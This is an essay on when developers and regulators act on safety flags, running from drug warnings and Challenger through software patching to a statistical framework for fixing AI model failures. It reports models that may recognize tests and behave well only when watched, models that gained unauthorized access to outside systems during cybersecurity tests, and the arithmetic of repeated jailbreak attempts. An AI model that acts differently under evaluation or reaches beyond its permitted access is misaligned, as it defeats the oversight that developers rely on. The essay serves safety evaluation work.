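Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known case of a company and a regulator waiting too long to act. The FDA approved it in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. In 2000 the VIGOR trial confirmed that benefit in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. But 20 people taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The published paper included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group.

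Merck suggested that naproxen had protected people's hearts and that rofecoxib had done no harm. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial couldn't rule this out. But to explain the whole difference in heart attacks between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, which would have made it far more effective than aspirin. Chance might have exaggerated the difference, but that was a reason to collect more data quickly.

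In April 2002 the FDA added the heart findings to the label, without a boxed warning. Merck did not complete a trial designed to settle the question. The answer came from APPROVe, which tested whether rofecoxib could prevent colon polyps and, unlike VIGOR, had a placebo group. Forty-six people taking the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on September 30, 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

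Soon afterwards, Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the randomized trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk with rofecoxib was 2.3 times as high as in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

Their analysis was done in hindsight. Recalculating the total after every new trial, for every drug and every side effect, would raise many false alarms. VIGOR also supplied much of the early evidence, but Jüni's team found no clear sign that the risk depended on whether the comparison was with naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. Joseph Ross and colleagues later looked only at trials with placebo groups and found that the excess risk was borderline statistically significant by June 2001.

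The delay probably did a lot of harm. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate depends on assumptions about who took the drug and for how long, but even a small fraction of those cases would far outweigh the harm from a needless investigation.

### The antidepressant warning

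In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants can increase suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. *Suicide in pediatrics* reports that the signal came from 24 trials with about 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo, and nobody in the trials died by suicide.

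The original trials had recorded these events inconsistently, so to confirm the signal, the FDA had experts at Columbia University reclassify them without knowing who had taken the drug. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that the increase was still there. The agency then examined 372 trials with 99,231 adults. *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) reports that among adults under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times as high with the drugs. There was no overall effect between ages 25 and 64, and the drugs were protective from 65 onward.

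The dispute is mainly about the warning's effects. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, with weekly visits for the first month. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, found 34 studies of these effects and kept the 11 whose designs they considered strong enough. Only one of those measured monitoring, and it found no increase. Doctors followed the recommended schedule for fewer than 5% of young patients both before and after the warning, according to MDedge's *FDA Antidepressant Warnings Tied to Increase in Suicidality*.

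In the same review, seven studies found that antidepressant use fell by 20% to 50% after the warnings, and four found that depression diagnoses and visits fell by 20% to 45%. Three found a rise in suicide deaths or in poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a stand-in for suicide attempts. In an account republished by RiverBender, Lu and colleagues estimated that there were almost 6,000 additional suicides among adolescents and young adults from 2005 to 2010.

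Critics accept few of these conclusions. Spielmans and Parry (2021), in *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides*, point out that antidepressant use among young people fell by less than one percentage point in an earlier (2014) study by Lu's team. NEJM Journal Watch reports a 31% fall among adolescents in the same study. Both figures can be right, because the 31% is a relative fall and only a few percent of adolescents were taking the drugs to begin with. The study also found 22% more poisonings among adolescents but no change in completed suicides. Lu's team had cited two researchers' work to support using poisonings as a measure, but those researchers replied that poisonings were a poor guide to suicide attempts.

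The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that the warning caused deaths. US youth suicides rose in 2004, but according to Stone and colleagues, youth prescriptions didn't fall until 2005, so the drop in prescriptions can't explain that rise. Between early 2005 and the end of 2007, prescriptions fell by 20%, while suicide rates fell by 30% among girls aged 15 to 19 and by 13% among boys of that age. Prescriptions were back to their earlier level by about 2011, two or three years before the steep rise in girls' suicides began.

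Stone and colleagues are defending a warning that rests partly on their own research for the FDA, but anyone can check these figures against public data. The figures don't prove that the warning was harmless, because suicide rates might have fallen further without it, and population totals can't show what happened to the patients who went untreated. The opposing paper, *Response to “Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides”* (2021), argues that nobody can randomize a national warning, so carefully designed before-and-after studies are the best evidence available.

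The evidence is strong that antidepressants increase suicidal thoughts and behavior in some young people, and fairly strong that treatment fell for several years after the warning. Prescriptions also fell among adults up to 54, so news coverage and lower spending on advertising may have caused some of the decline. The evidence that the warning increased suicides is weak. But there is almost no evidence that it led to closer monitoring, which was its purpose, and that failure would have been easier to measure and correct early on than any effect on deaths.

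The argument over the antidepressant warning continues. Khan, Arora and Prasad (2026), in *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, blame it for an increase in youth suicide and want the FDA to move it to a less prominent part of the label. Stone and colleagues reply that its prominence helps doctors recognize a drug reaction that they might otherwise mistake for worsening depression and treat with a higher dose. In Britain, the drug regulator announced measures in October 2026 to explain the suicide risk more clearly to all patients (MHRA, *Antidepressants*, 2026). *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026) reports that these include a warning card that pharmacies could hand out.

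### Warnings on menopausal hormones

In the 1990s more than a quarter of US women took estrogen, alone or with a second hormone, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). Many hoped it would prevent heart disease as well as relieve menopause symptoms. The Women's Health Initiative tested this in more than 26,000 women and linked the pills to strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. After the first results in 2002, prescriptions fell sharply, including among younger women, and the FDA put a boxed warning on all estrogen products.

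The extra risk to each woman was real but small. For every 10,000 women who took the combined pill for a year, there were about eight more breast cancers and eight more strokes, and five fewer hip fractures. The participants were 63 on average, more than ten years older than most women who want treatment for menopausal symptoms. The warning also covered low-dose vaginal products, which the trials had not tested and which put very little estrogen into the blood.

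On November 10, 2025, the FDA began removing the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. It kept the warning about cancer of the uterine lining on estrogen-only products that act on the whole body. The US health department said that the original study enrolled older women and tested a formulation no longer in common use, and that the increase in breast cancer it found was not statistically significant. The FDA has since approved new labels for a first group of six products, and 29 companies have submitted changes.

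Many specialists had wanted the warning removed from vaginal products for years. Most objections are to the wider change and to how the agency made it. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that a panel convened by FDA commissioner Marty Makary in July 2025 had recommended lifting the warnings. But the agency did not hold its usual formal advisory meeting. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit, said this undermined the FDA's credibility because scientists had not scrutinized the research at such a meeting.

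The official case also leaves out important evidence. The 2002 breast cancer result was borderline, but longer follow-up of the same women showed a clear increase with the combined pill. It showed fewer breast cancers with estrogen alone, so a single warning for both never fit the evidence well. HHS also says that treatment may cut heart disease by as much as 50% and Alzheimer's disease by 35%. Randomized trials have not firmly established either benefit, and presenting them as likely benefits could mislead women, as the old warning did.

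JoAnn Manson, a Harvard physician who helped lead the Women's Health Initiative, told OPB that the boxed warning scared everyone away, and that without it people might pay more attention to how the risks differ by age and health. A label that gave separate risks for each product and age group would have been more accurate than a label with the original box or one with no box.

### Deciding on the signal and the response separately

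Drug regulators now try to decide separately whether there is a signal, whether it is confirmed, and how to respond. Staff at the European Medicines Agency first check whether the records support a possible signal, then rank it by urgency and assess the wider evidence. A committee recommends a response only after this assessment, and the response can range from routine monitoring to new label wording or withdrawal. The FDA publishes a list of potential signals every quarter and states that being listed does not mean a drug has the risk.

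Separating these decisions is useful because each needs different evidence. A signal can come from a crude screen, as long as the screen misses few serious harms. Confirmation needs data that didn't produce the signal, such as data from the SHARP and IMPROVE-IT trials for ezetimibe. The response depends on what doctors and patients will do next, which no one can predict from the confirmed risk alone.

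An FDA panel agreed that there was a signal for suicidal thoughts and behavior with epilepsy drugs but opposed a boxed warning because it thought the box might do more harm than good, according to a summary in Pink Sheet's *FDA Extends Antidepressant “Black Box” Warning On Suicidality To Young Adults*. People who stop taking an epilepsy drug can have dangerous seizures.

Regulators can act on a safety signal while they wait for confirmation. After the VIGOR trial, the FDA could have told doctors to avoid rofecoxib in patients at high risk of a heart attack, and required a placebo-controlled trial of the drug's heart risk by a set deadline. Some of those patients would have had more stomach bleeding on older painkillers, but that harm was known and limited. The FDA could have lifted the restriction if the trial had found no heart risk.

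Regulators also need a way to withdraw a safety measure when the reason for it no longer holds. GLP-1 drugs for weight loss carried a warning about suicidal thoughts. In January 2026, after reviewing the evidence and finding no increased risk, the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Issues Removal of Suicidal Behavior and Ideation Warning From GLP-1 RAs*). The hormone warnings had stayed on the label for more than twenty years.

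## When is it right to fix every flaw that is found?

The main reason to consider requiring developers to fix every confirmed flaw, however rarely it shows up, is that attackers look for flaws in software and AI systems and exploit them. Drug regulators, by contrast, can often take time to confirm a safety signal, partly because nobody is trying to trigger the side effect.

### An attacker needs only one failure

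A low average failure rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time. If each try is independent, an attacker who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, and one who asks 5,000 times has a 99.3% chance. The attacker can also try different wordings and share one that works.

Some failures also do permanent harm. Once someone has copied working instructions for a weapon, nobody can take them back. A filter that blocks too much wastes users' time, but the developer can loosen it later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter. When a flaw could do permanent harm and the fix can be undone, it often makes sense to apply the fix first and check its effects afterwards.

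### Explaining flags away

Developers who can choose which flags to act on may find reasons to ignore inconvenient ones. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets.

Engineers first saw damage to these seals in 1981, on the second shuttle flight. The design didn't allow for any damage, but the shuttle had come back safely, so they found reasons to consider the damage tolerable. Each safe return made the next case look more normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalization of deviance. In 1985 NASA made the seals a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight up to and including Challenger's last.

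On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold. Their warning was stronger than it looked, because the discussion centered on flights with damaged seals, some of which had taken place in warm weather. A presidential commission later included the undamaged flights. Seals were damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.3%.

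Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures, which allowed them to accept a known risk. A strict rule would have removed that option. Merck's explanation for the heart attacks among rofecoxib patients and OpenAI's decision to launch its GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts suggest that the problem isn't unique to NASA.

Even under a rule that every flaw must be fixed, people have to decide what counts as a flaw, and a team under pressure can become harder to convince that something is one. A strict rule can also lead to hasty repairs. After the Challenger accident, NASA stopped flying the shuttle for more than two and a half years while it redesigned the booster joint. A rule that demanded a quick fix after each damaged seal might have produced a series of small changes to a bad design.

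### Faults that tests miss

If a test catches 40% of real faults, a developer who has found 10 has probably missed about 15. Tests of advanced AI models probably miss some important faults. In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers don't want) was low as of July.

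The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing.

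Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test can pass while still having a fault. This is a reason to take each detected fault seriously, but also to fix it carefully, because training the model only on the flagged case might teach it to recognize that kind of test.

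Finding one flaw can reveal others. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, including one with a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. The review found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

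All four cases came from tests that the same outside partner had built, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Fixing the three affected tests one by one would have left the fourth undiscovered, so the useful response was to look for the shared cause wherever it might appear.

A developer can estimate how many faults remain by having two teams search independently. Suppose the first team finds 30 faults and the second finds 20, including 6 that the first team also found. The first team found 30% of the faults the second team found, so it has probably found about 30% of all faults, which puts the total at about 100. Together the teams have found 44, which leaves about 56. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

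If the developer fixes all 44, an attacker who independently finds three of the original 100 faults still has a 92% chance that at least one of them works. If the developer had found and fixed 90, the chance would be 27%. Two arguments for strict rules therefore conflict. When more faults remain undiscovered, each discovery is more worrying, but fixing only the faults already found helps less. A developer in that position may gain more by removing a cause the faults share or restricting who can use the system.

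### Rare faults and faulty fixes in software

In 1984 Edward Adams, a researcher at IBM, asked whether customers should install fixes for software faults that had not yet caused them trouble. He assumed that each fault causes problems at random, at its own average rate, and found that these rates varied enormously. About a third of the faults in the IBM products he studied were so rare that a single user would run into any given one about once in 5,000 years.

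A small number of common faults caused most of the trouble, and customers usually discovered them soon after a product came out. Adams concluded that early fixes for those faults were worth installing in advance. For most faults found later, a typical customer would do better to wait for a problem before installing a fix, because installation takes work and can introduce new errors.

Suppose a fault affects each user once in 5,000 years on average, and the fix has a 1% chance of causing each user one equally serious problem. Over ten years, the fix prevents an average of 0.002 problems per user and causes 0.01, or five times as many. This ratio does not depend on the number of users.

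Adams's reasoning doesn't hold if someone triggers the fault on purpose. An attacker who knows the right input can trigger a fault every day that would otherwise occur once in 5,000 years. So the reasoning applies to a model that formats an unusual kind of table badly, but not to a jailbreak.

The 1% in this example is probably optimistic for large systems. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled post-release bug fixes from four operating systems. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. The error rate was highest, at 39%, for fixes to concurrency bugs, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other.

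Inexperience with the code was part of the problem, since in 27% of the incorrect fixes the developer had never worked on the files involved. AI developers may have more trouble with this, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. Still, most of the fixes in the study were not found to be faulty, and an incorrect fix may leave the old bug in place rather than create a new one. These figures are a reason to test fixes thoroughly rather than give up on them.

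### How long to wait before installing a security patch

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated patching as a race between two risks. The longer an administrator waits, the more time other people have to discover that the patch is faulty, but attackers also have more time to break in. If installing the patch costs almost nothing, the administrator should do it as soon as

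chance that the patch is faulty ≤ C × chance of a break-in without it

where C is the cost of recovering from a break-in divided by the cost of recovering from a bad patch.

To estimate the first risk, Beattie and colleagues looked at 112 patches for security flaws recorded from 1999 to 2001. The software makers later revised or withdrew 20 of them (18%), and 3 of the 19 replacement patches also turned out to be faulty. Half of the 20 problems were found within about 17 days, but one took 500 days.

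After 17 days, 10 of the 102 patches that still looked sound were faulty, so the risk of a bad patch had fallen from 18% to about 10%. Suppose a break-in does five times as much harm as a bad patch. The administrator should then install the patch at once if the chance of a break-in is above 3.6%, but it is better to wait about 17 days if the chance is between 2% and 3.6%.

Beattie and colleagues suggested waiting 10 or 30 days before patching, the points at which the discovery of bad patches seemed to slow down. Those exact dates are uncertain because they are based on only 20 faulty patches. The advice was for administrators who couldn't test every patch themselves, not for sites at high risk of attack. The researchers cited experiments in which attackers broke into unpatched computers within days. They also admitted that waiting would work much less well if everyone did it, because fewer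 people would be trying patches and finding the bad ones.

### Does fixing flaws reduce attacks?

Publishing a patch can help attackers, who may study it to find the flaw and then attack computers whose owners haven't installed it. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether researchers who find a flaw should report it at all. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow publication. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw may never cause any harm. But with probability p, attackers find it themselves and use it secretly, at a cost of C_priv, before the public attacks begin anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

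p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

The probability p depends on how many flaws the software has. If there are few, someone will probably find the same one again, and each fix should make the next flaw harder to find. Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate of discovery in four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000 and found no clear trend in any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. Even an analysis biased in favor of fixing suggested that it took about 2.5 years to find half of the flaws.

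Rescorla added that a delayed cost is easier to bear than an immediate one. Even if attackers would eventually rediscover every flaw, at a 3% annual discount rate immediate reporting would be worthwhile only if secret discovery by attackers made the total cost about 12% higher than reporting did. He concluded that the data showed too little benefit from finding flaws to justify the effort, though he didn't claim to have proved that finding them is useless. He suggested putting more of that effort into faster patching and recovery from attacks.

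Critics disputed both p and C_priv. Cramer (2004), on the Bugtraq security mailing list, challenged the assumption that rediscovery is very unlikely. Another mailing-list reply, also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, objected that Rescorla had left out large automated attacks. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, could do far more damage through a flaw no defender knew about.

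Ozment (2005) measured rediscovery directly in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Of the 182 flaws that Microsoft credited outside researchers with reporting from 2002 to 2004, at least two researchers had independently found 14 (7.7%) before Microsoft released a patch. The true share is probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every report and attackers don't report the flaws they find.

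With p at 7.7%, reporting a flaw reduces total harm only if secret attacks do at least 12 times as much harm as public ones. But Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch, and an unreported flaw can last for years. If people rediscovered 7.7% of the remaining flaws every three months, they would find about 80% within five years. Reporting would then reduce total harm, before any discounting of future harm, even if secret attacks did just a quarter as much harm as public ones. The real rate probably falls over time, since people find the obvious flaws first, so the threshold for most flaws lies between these two.

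Later research found more evidence that fixing flaws leaves fewer to find. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied 7.5 years of the OpenBSD operating system. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% were already in the code when the period began, and flaws in this old code were reported less often as time passed. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. OpenBSD's developers are unusually concerned with security, so other software may improve more slowly.

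The case for fixing every flaw is stronger for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Much of the harm in Rescorla's calculation arises because users are slow to install published patches, but this developer can fix the model for everyone at once without publishing the details. Rescorla noted that fixing flaws without disclosing them might change his conclusion. The advantage disappears if people can download the model, because they can keep using old copies. Fixes to a model may also last less well than fixes to OpenBSD, because a newly trained model can have new flaws, while most of OpenBSD's old code stays the same.

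### The outages of November 2026

AI has recently made software flaws much easier to find, and organizations are rushing to patch them. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series of failures that began on November 11 with a worldwide Microsoft outage. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had outages within the week.

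The NSA case has the clearest reported link to patching. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, and authorities urged everyone to update. On November 17, an internal NSA network for classified communications went down. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had not restarted properly after the PHP patches. The two accounts are compatible, since routine maintenance often includes patching.

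The other causes are less clear. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer. It didn't say what the fix was for, but it said AI had not caused the failure. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks had also connected outages to patches for flaws found by AI. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

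These cases show that a security fix can take down an important system, but not how often this happens. Nobody has published how many organizations installed the same patches without trouble, or how many attacks the patches prevented. Closing a flaw in software that runs websites around the world could be worth one outage at the NSA.

Waiting to install a patch has also become more dangerous than it was in 2002. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use AI to study security patches and work out how to exploit the flaws they fix. On the day of the NSA outage, US authorities were urging organizations to install another urgent patch, for a flaw in the Java programming language that a startup had found with AI. An organization can reduce both risks by testing a patch on a copy of its system, then installing it on a few machines before the rest.

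### Conditions that favor fixing everything

Requiring a fix for every flagged failure makes most sense when the possible harm is severe, an adversary is looking for the failure, the flag is reliable, and there is an easy, narrow and reversible fix. Suppose testers find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Experts confirm that the instructions would work, and a filter can block such requests while stopping few harmless ones. The developer should install the filter even if the prompt succeeds only once in 10,000 tries. It should also commit in advance to fixing similar failures, so that nobody can argue for an exception just before a launch.

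Many cases meet only some of these conditions:

| Case | Condition that is missing | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged seals on the space shuttle | A cheap fix | Stop flying until engineers have redesigned the joint |
| IBM's rarest faults | Severe harm and an adversary | Leave them until they cause trouble |
| An urgent patch for a critical system | A fix known to be safe | Test it on a copy, restrict access meanwhile, and install it in stages |
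| The June 2026 bypass of Fable 5's filter | Harm beyond what weaker models already allow, and a narrow fix | Watch for misuse while developing a more precise filter |

No adversary was trying to exploit the shuttle's flaw, and the flaw had no easy repair, but the harm was so severe and the evidence so strong that it was wrong to keep flying. In such cases, a strict rule should require the operator to remove the danger, by taking the system out of service if necessary, and give engineers time to find a repair that works.

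When the harm would be severe but the flag may be wrong, the developer can temporarily block the flagged behavior while checking whether the flag is right, much as the FDA could have restricted rofecoxib during a further trial.

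## How should a safety framework decide which flags call for a fix?

A developer should fix a flagged failure when the harm the fix is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it is likely to cause. The comparison needs four estimates:

- p, the probability that the fault is real
- L, the harm the fault would cause if the developer left it alone
- e, the share of that harm the fix would remove
- C, the expected harm of the fix itself, including needless refusals, new faults and staff time

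If the fault is real, the fix prevents e × L of harm. If the flag is a false alarm, it prevents nothing. On average it therefore prevents p × e × L, and it costs C either way. The fix is worth making when peL is greater than C, or

p > C/(eL)

L and C can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one. Suppose a fix removes 60% of the harm (e = 0.6) and has an expected cost of 3:

| Harm if the fault is real and stays (L) | Fix if p is above |
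|---|---|
| 4 | 125%, so never |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |

In the earlier example with 400 tested behaviors, 16 of the 35 flags were real, so p was 46%. That is slightly too low to justify this fix for a fault with L = 10, but about 90 times the threshold for a fault with L = 1,000. In the top row, this fix isn't worth making even for a confirmed fault, so the developer should look for a less harmful fix or leave the fault alone.

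### Estimating the four quantities

The best source for p is the developer's record of what share of past flags from the same test and grader turned out to be real. In the Microsoft study of an AI grader, p was only 23% for a flagged answer. Without such a record, the developer can calculate p from the base rate, the power and the false-alarm rate, though the base rate will be partly a guess.

L depends on how often people encounter the failure, how many of them act on it and how badly it hurts them. L should include only the harm the failure adds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes this approach to misuse. It treats the extra risk from releasing Google's model as probably low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

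For dangerous requests, L also depends on whether the model can answer accurately enough to be useful. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and compliance in four models that are now old. GPT-4o answered at least 70% of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly and complied with 50% of dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 was about as accurate but complied with less than 15%. A compliance rate of 50% would matter much less in a model that answered most of the chemistry questions incorrectly.

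When L is uncertain, the developer should use its average rather than its most likely value, because for the most dangerous faults, nearly all of L can come from an unlikely outcome. Suppose a fault has a 99% chance of doing 1 unit of harm and a 1% chance of doing 10,000. The most likely value, 1, would never justify the fix, but the average, about 101, lowers the threshold to about 5%.

The developer can measure e by testing the fix on reworded versions of the request, though e will fall if attackers find a way around the fix. The developer can also measure part of C. A filter that blocks an extra 2% of 50,000 harmless requests a month adds 1,000 needless refusals. Other costs, such as computing, appear in the budget. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

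Uncertainty about C matters most for minor faults. If C could be anything from 1 to 9, the threshold for L = 10 is between 17% and 150%, so the developer can't decide without better estimates. For L = 1,000, the threshold is between 0.17% and 1.5%, so a flag with a p of 46% calls for a fix wherever C falls in that range.

The formula works poorly when L is extremely large. If someone claims that L is a million, the threshold falls to 0.0005%, and nobody can estimate a probability that small from test results. Almost any flag would then qualify, even an invented one. When the claimed L is this large, it is more useful to look for a response with a very low C than to argue about p.

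### When to test again first

A developer can also retest before deciding. Suppose p is 46%, and a fresh, independent test would catch 80% of real faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound behaviors. The table gives the average benefit of each policy, minus its harm, before counting the cost of the test:

| Policy | L = 10 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Fix it at once | −0.3 | 271 |
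| Retest, and fix it only if it fails again | 1.0 | 218 |

For the smaller harm, retesting turns a small expected loss into an expected gain. For the larger harm, retesting loses about 53 units, because the second test misses a fifth of the real faults, which the developer then leaves in place.

Waiting for a test result makes sense only when it could change what the developer does. For L = 1,000, the second test couldn't justify changing the decision. One clean retest lowers p from 46% to 15%, still 30 times the 0.5% threshold. It would take four clean retests in a row to bring p below the threshold, and only if their errors were independent.

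### What a clean test shows

Suppose a behavior has a failure rate of r, and n independent trials produce no failures. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the bound is about 3/n:

| Clean trials | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
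|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A developer who reruns a repaired prompt 30 times without a failure has shown only that the model probably fails on it less than one time in ten.

The same reasoning applies when a company wants to say that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats this as a one-sided test. The tester picks a safety threshold p₀, runs n independent trials and counts the successes, meaning trials in which the model does the dangerous thing. The tester starts by assuming that the true success rate is at least p₀, and may reject that assumption only if so few successes would be improbable at a rate of p₀.

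With p₀ at 1% and a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model whose rate is exactly 1%, an exact calculation gives these sample sizes:

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The smallest test is as safe as the others but wrongly holds back about a quarter of models that are ten times better than the threshold. A larger test can allow an isolated success without becoming less strict.

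Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, in which the tester checks the evidence after every trial. The tester divides the probability of the results so far at a low success rate, such as 0.1%, by their probability at p₀. Each trial without a success multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, an increase of just under 1%, and each success divides it by ten. The tester declares the ability absent if the ratio gets high enough and gives up trying to show absence if it falls too low.

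If the upper limit is 20, a model with a true rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of reaching it, no matter how often the tester checks the results. A run with no successes reaches the limit after 332 trials, compared with 473 trials in the fixed test that allows one success. A run with one success needs 587, unless the success comes so early that the tester stops before then. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, the sequential test gives the same guarantees as a fixed one with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

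They also provide corrections for testing many abilities at once, including Bonferroni's. To clear 20 abilities with an overall error rate of 5%, a tester needs 597 clean trials for each, about twice as many as for one ability tested alone. When developers look for faults, a Bonferroni correction makes them miss many, but here it makes the tester more cautious because it limits the chance of declaring a dangerous model safe.

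Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too little data to support the thresholds their policy claims implied, though the claims may still be true. For example, fifty attempts without a success leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate, so they can't support a claim that a model succeeds less than once in a thousand tries.

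### Where the 3/n bound fails

The bound assumes independent trials, and a thousand prompts from ten templates may contain little more information than a few dozen unrelated ones. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound on the true failure rate doubles to about 6/n.

More fundamentally, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that test results support statistical predictions about tasks from the same set, but real tasks don't come from standardized sets. An attacker will look for prompts that the test left out.

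When a harm is very rare, a test that finds no failures may be almost no evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which such a result can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. For example, a model that does something catastrophic once in a million requests will pass a test of 10,000 requests about 99% of the time.

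The theorem assumes independent trials, but the same paper shows that the limit is tighter if a model recognizes that it is being tested and follows a single strategy in all the tests. Every test then reveals only what that strategy allows, so combining different kinds of evidence doesn't get around the limit. For such harms, a developer has to rely on measures that work even when no test has found the fault, such as restrictions on who can use the model.

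### Following one flag through the process

These calculations are useful only if they fit into a routine that staff can follow under pressure. The company should set most of the rules before any flag arrives, with stricter deadlines for greater harm. One possible version is:

| Severity | Example | First review | Before confirmation | Share of false flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Badly formatted table | Within a month | Nothing | 10% |
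| Serious | Advice that could injure a user | Within two days | A warning or narrow restriction | 20% |
| Severe | Usable help with a weapon | Within hours | A temporary block | No fixed limit |

Suppose a user reports that a household-advice chatbot recommended cleaning a drain with bleach and vinegar, which together release chlorine gas. Staff record the full conversation, the model version, the system prompt and the sampling settings. They do this for every flag, including those they later dismiss, because otherwise the company can't work out how often each kind of flag is real. They rate this one serious and add a warning about mixing products to answers on drain cleaning.

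They then write 200 new prompts about cleaning, run them on the unchanged model and have two different graders check the answers. A person settles any disagreement. The company's limit for dangerous answers is 1%, so a model at the limit would give about two. This one gives seven, for a p-value of 0.004. If a real fault of this kind typically produces a 4% failure rate, seven failures are about 43 times as probable with the fault as without it. That raises p, the probability that the fault is real, from 46% to about 97%.

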